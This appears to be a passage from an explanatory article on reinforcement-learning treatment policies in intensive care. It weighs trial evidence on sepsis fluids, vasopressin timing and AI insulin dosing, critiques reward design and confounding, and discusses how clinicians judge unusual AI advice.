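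This reply is convincing when researchers use rules to test a finished policy, because a violation gives them a reason to examine the case and a wrong threshold wastes only their time. It is weaker when they use the rules in training, since optimisation can push the policy towards whatever the rules omit. If a rule is a hard limit, a wrong threshold changes the treatment the program recommends.

Clinicians broke the low-pressure rule 54% of the time, which is surprisingly often for an action that is supposed to be nearly always wrong. Before a hospital used the rule as a hard limit, independent doctors could review a random sample of the 15,630 cases with the full notes. The policy's lower rate of breaking the rule would count in its favour if most of the patients had needed treatment. If most had been safe without it, the rule would need exceptions, perhaps for patients who are awake and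 have normal lactate.

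## When a policy that departs from practice may be right

In 1998, a program that recommended small ventilator breaths for patients with ARDS would have broken an accepted norm and, going by the later ARDSNet trial, saved lives. Researchers who counted every departure from practice as a failure would have rejected it.

### Norms as a standard

The norm in sepsis treatment is often unclear. Komorowski and colleagues list questions that decades of research have left open, including how much fluid a patient needs and when to start a vasopressor. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* shows how widely doctors can differ. Without AI advice, American critical care physicians given the same patient chose, between them, an average of 7.7 different treatments out of 14 to 16 options. In 47% of decisions, they picked a treatment that a panel of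 five experts had rated best. The cases were deliberately difficult, but doctors are most likely to want advice on difficult cases.

A policy that only copied doctors would never break a norm and might be convenient, but it couldn't improve on their decisions. One intensive-care clinician interviewed for *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) imagined a tool that agreed with 95% of a doctor's own decisions and could run overnight without waking anyone.

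These arguments show that a departure can be right, but not how often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten of a policy's departures would help patients. Researchers test each departure on past records, and 90% of the helpful ones pass, along with 60% of the others. (The 60% is plausible, since such tests have ranked random doses and no treatment above doctors' decisions.) Out of 100 departures, 9 helpful ones and 54 others would pass, so a departure that passes has a 14% chance of being helpful. If researchers instead used a randomised trial that 80% of the helpful departures and 2.5% of the others would pass, about 8 helpful ones and 2 others would pass, and the chance would rise to 78%.

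This is the argument for favouring norms by default when the evidence is retrospective. Patients also die when doctors follow bad norms, as CAST and ARDSNet both showed. But the default only needs to apply to routine treatment, so norms can still be tested in trials. The doctors who opposed CAST objected even to testing the norm.

### Later trials of fluids and blood pressure in sepsis

The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Three large randomised trials have since tested related changes.

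| Trial | Patients | Comparison | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 trial (2020) | 2,600 aged 65 or over, on vasopressors for low blood pressure | MAP target of 60–65 mmHg, or usual care | 41.0% or 43.8% at 90 days |
| CLASSIC (2022) | 1,554 with septic shock in intensive care | Restricted or standard fluid | 42.3% or 42.1% at 90 days |
| CLOVERS (2023) | 1,563 with low blood pressure from sepsis | Less fluid and earlier vasopressors, or more fluid first | 14.0% or 14.9% before going home, by day 90 |

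CLOVERS tested the treatment closest to the policy's advice. Patients in its restrictive group received about two litres less fluid in the first 24 hours, and 59% of them received a vasopressor, compared with 37% of the other group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in mortality ran from 4.4 percentage points lower with restriction to 2.6 points higher. In CLASSIC it ran from 4.7 points lower to 4.9 points higher. Neither trial found that restricting fluid was harmful, so the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice was not reckless, although restriction could still raise or lower mortality by a few percentage points.

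The same intervals are evidence against a benefit as large as its developers estimated. Their estimates implied that mortality would fall by roughly 15 percentage points, and neither trial showed a reduction close to that.

The trials gave everyone in a group the same strategy, whereas the policy adapts its doses to the patient. It could therefore do better than either strategy, because an average effect of zero can hide benefit in some patients and harm in others. Suppose less fluid lowers mortality by 10 points in half of patients and raises it by 10 points in the other half. Both strategies then have the same overall mortality, and giving each patient the right one lowers it by 5 points. But to lower it by 15 points this way, the effects would have to be 30 points in each direction. It is hard to believe that effects that large have gone unnoticed in two such familiar treatments.

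The 65 trial tested a blood pressure target below the norm. It was still running in 2019 when Komorowski and colleagues, answering their critics, cited it as a sign that the usual MAP target of 65 might not suit every patient. Mortality was about 3 percentage points lower with the lower target (confidence interval from about 7 points lower to 1 point higher). A policy that tolerated a MAP of 62 in an older patient on vasopressors would therefore break the norm without evident harm. The trial doesn't support leaving a patient near 50 untreated. It also doesn't support the AI Clinician's extra vasopressor, since a lower target means less of the drug.

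### A learned rule for starting vasopressin

A more recent policy decides only when to start one drug, vasopressin, in septic shock. Doctors usually treat septic shock with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may then add vasopressin as a second one. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a 2026 review, puts the guideline threshold for adding it at a norepinephrine dose of about 0.25 to 0.50 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained the policy to make this decision each hour, using data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. The reward combined death in hospital with changes in lactate, MAP, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose.

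They then compared the rule with doctors' decisions for 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals.

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| SOFA score at the start | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate at the start (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

All values except those in the first row are medians. The rule had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment, and when treatment matched the rule, the adjusted odds of death were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Few learned policies have been externally validated so broadly, and the odds ratio measures deaths instead of the whole reward.

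The reward is still open to objection. According to Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, it subtracts 20 for a death and adds 1 when the norepinephrine dose falls, so small rewards can add up to more than the penalty for a death. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, dose reductions in each of the first 12 hours add 11.4, while a death at hour 60 subtracts 10.9.

Vasopressin raises blood pressure, which lets doctors reduce norepinephrine. The original SOFA score counts norepinephrine but not vasopressin, so if the researchers used that version, the score can also fall. Three of the reward's five parts could then improve just because one drug had partly replaced another. A reward with this fault would favour giving vasopressin to nearly everyone, as the rule does.

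Kalimouttou and colleagues repeated the analysis with equal weights for the five parts, and the results were no longer statistically significant. Murray and colleagues point out that equal weights make death matter even less, and suggest the opposite test, in which the smaller rewards can never add up to more than the penalty for death.

Confounding is the other main worry. The records did not include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control, and Murray and colleagues add antibiotics to the list. Kalimouttou and colleagues also acknowledge that doctors who start vasopressin early may simply be watching the patient more closely. They measured how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the result, using a number called the E-value:

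E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

RR is the risk ratio, inverted if it is below 1. For a common outcome, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio, so 0.81 becomes 0.9, or 1.11 when inverted, and E is 1.46. A factor that made both death and departure from the rule 46% more likely could account for the whole association. For the end of the confidence interval closer to 1, 0.91, E is only 1.27.

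Another check found that agreement with the rule did not predict whether patients died in odd-numbered or even-numbered time blocks, as expected. This is little reassurance, because late antibiotics would raise the risk of death equally in both, so the check would not detect their effect.

The result also changed with the set-up. It was no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps, and with a discount factor of 0.95 the odds ratio moved to 0.91, with an interval that included 1. The learned rule beat three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7, but Murray and colleagues consider those thresholds too late to be clinically relevant and propose comparing the learned rule with a threshold of 0.25.

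Earlier trials of vasopressin and similar drugs give some reason for doubt. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. However, no randomised trial had established when to start the drug, so the rule does not contradict the earlier trials.

Kalimouttou and colleagues did not test the rule on patients and say that randomised trials would be needed before bedside use. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to introduce the model in hospitals. A trial of earlier vasopressin is under way, but it does not use the learned rule. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes VASSPR, in which 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternate between starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 and waiting until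 it reaches 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. If fewer patients die with the lower threshold, that will support the rule's general shift towards earlier vasopressin, but not its recommendations for individual patients.

### Learned insulin doses tried on patients

Insulin policies have progressed further. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed RL-DITR, which recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, the form in which the body responds poorly to insulin. They used the records of 12,981 patients to build a model of how glucose changes, and the policy learned by trying doses on that model. The training also kept the policy's doses close to those doctors gave.

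The researchers first compared RL-DITR with 15 doctors on 40 past patients, taking an expert panel's doses as correct. Its average error was 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones. This test counted every departure from the panel's doses as an error, even if the different dose was better.

Sixteen patients then received treatment with the system's help. Their average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and none had severe hypoglycaemia. There was no control group, and glucose often falls when hospital staff adjust insulin every day. A true rate of severe hypoglycaemia as high as 21% would also be compatible with seeing no cases in 16 patients.

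A 2025 trial, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, compared a system of this general kind with clinicians. It randomised 149 adults with type 2 diabetes to insulin doses set by an AI system or by senior specialists. Adverse events did not increase with the system. According to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review, patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range with the system and 73.6% with the specialists over five days. The interval for the difference ran from 2.7 percentage points worse with the system to 8.0 points better. The review describes the system as machine learning-driven, so it may not use reinforcement learning.

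Both studies suggest that a program can dose insulin about as well as experienced doctors, which would be useful where specialists are scarce. They are not evidence that a program's dose is right when it differs from the doctors' dose, and RL-DITR's training discouraged large differences.

### How clinicians judge unusual advice

A hospital might hope its doctors would accept a policy's good departures from practice and reject its bad ones. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician and showed its advice to 24 intensive-care clinicians. They chose four real patients for whom the advice differed from what doctors had most often done, and each clinician saw the advice for three.

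Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout. Twelve took parts of it, such as the fluid but not the vasopressor. Three followed it fully in some cases and rejected it in others, and two always accepted at least some of it. The clinicians chose the policy's treatment 42% of the time with the advice and 33% without it. Eight expected the program to follow the guidelines. One remarked, "I'm rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI", after it recommended vasopressors for a patient who did not have low blood pressure.

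The study can't show whether the clinicians distinguished sound departures from unsound ones, because nobody knew which were sound. Sivaraman and colleagues noticed that clinicians' trust rarely depended on the type of patient, which suggests that they were judging the program more than each recommendation. Eleven of them wanted to examine the patient further, for example with ultrasound, which seems a sensible response to strange advice.

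In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) wrote the treatment recommendations themselves, so they knew which were safe. They asked 38 physicians to treat a mannequin in a simulated ward. The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. However, the unsafe doses were extreme, such as a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Doctors can evidently catch gross errors, but they also reject some harmless advice, and a recommendation that improves on usual practice might look just as odd to them.

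The 2026 experiment used more realistic advice and compared the choices of 228 physicians with the expert panel's ratings. The program found 100 similar past cases for each patient and recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. With 12 possible treatments, each had an average of about eight cases, so chance could easily determine which had the lowest death rate. Physicians who always followed the recommendation would have chosen a top-rated treatment 32% of the time. Those who saw the recommendation chose one 56% of the time, compared with 47% for physicians without advice, but this difference was not statistically significant.

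Physicians who saw the recommendation chose that exact treatment more often than unaided physicians did, by about the same amount whether the advice was good or poor. But when the advice was poor, 39% chose a treatment one step away from it, compared with 26% of unaided physicians, and those nearby treatments were much more often top-rated than ones further away. So physicians had some ability to correct bad advice. However, the experts' ratings are themselves a norm. If the program had found a better treatment that the panel disliked, refusing it would have counted as a good decision.

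### Telling a discovery from a Goodhart failure

A mechanism strengthens the case for a policy if it explains why patients would benefit, not just why the reward would rise. Kalimouttou and colleagues note that patients in septic shock are often short of vasopressin, and that the drug may raise the filtering pressure in the kidneys. This fits their finding that patients treated in line with the rule less often needed a machine to replace kidney function. *Optimizing Timing and Dose* reports a similar association in VANISH, a randomised trial that started vasopressin early. But a plausible mechanism is weak evidence by itself. Doctors also had one for suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and some drugs that did so increased deaths.

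Enough patients in the same condition must also have received the treatment that the policy recommends for it. The rebuilt AI Clinician based its advice for the woman recovering from bypass surgery on six cases. The vasopressin rule is supported by far more data, but less than one would expect from its 10,217 validation patients. The rule recommended vasopressin for 2,362 patients who received it, but only 338 of them (14%) started it in the recommended hour.

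Researchers can also train policies on different rewards and check whether they all depart from practice in the same way. If a policy rewarded for survival alone also recommended early vasopressin for most patients, the bonus for reducing norepinephrine would no longer be a likely explanation. Such agreement is evidence against reward misspecification but not against estimation error, because every policy would learn from the same records, which lack information about antibiotics.

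A randomised trial can address both faults if it measures survival or another outcome patients care about instead of the reward. The most efficient design would randomise only patients for whom the policy and the doctor disagree. Suppose they disagree about 20% of patients, and that the policy's choice lowers those patients' mortality from 40% to 35%. A trial limited to them would need about 1,470 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In a trial of all patients, the difference would shrink to one percentage point, and the trial would need about 25 times as many patients.

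Such a trial should assign the treatment, not just show doctors the advice. Half of the clinicians in the interview study adopted only parts of the program's recommendations. If a trial of advice found no benefit, the policy might have been wrong, or too few doctors might have followed it. VASSPR will have a milder version of this problem because its doctors can depart from the assigned threshold. Its investigators will therefore need to compare what each patient actually received.
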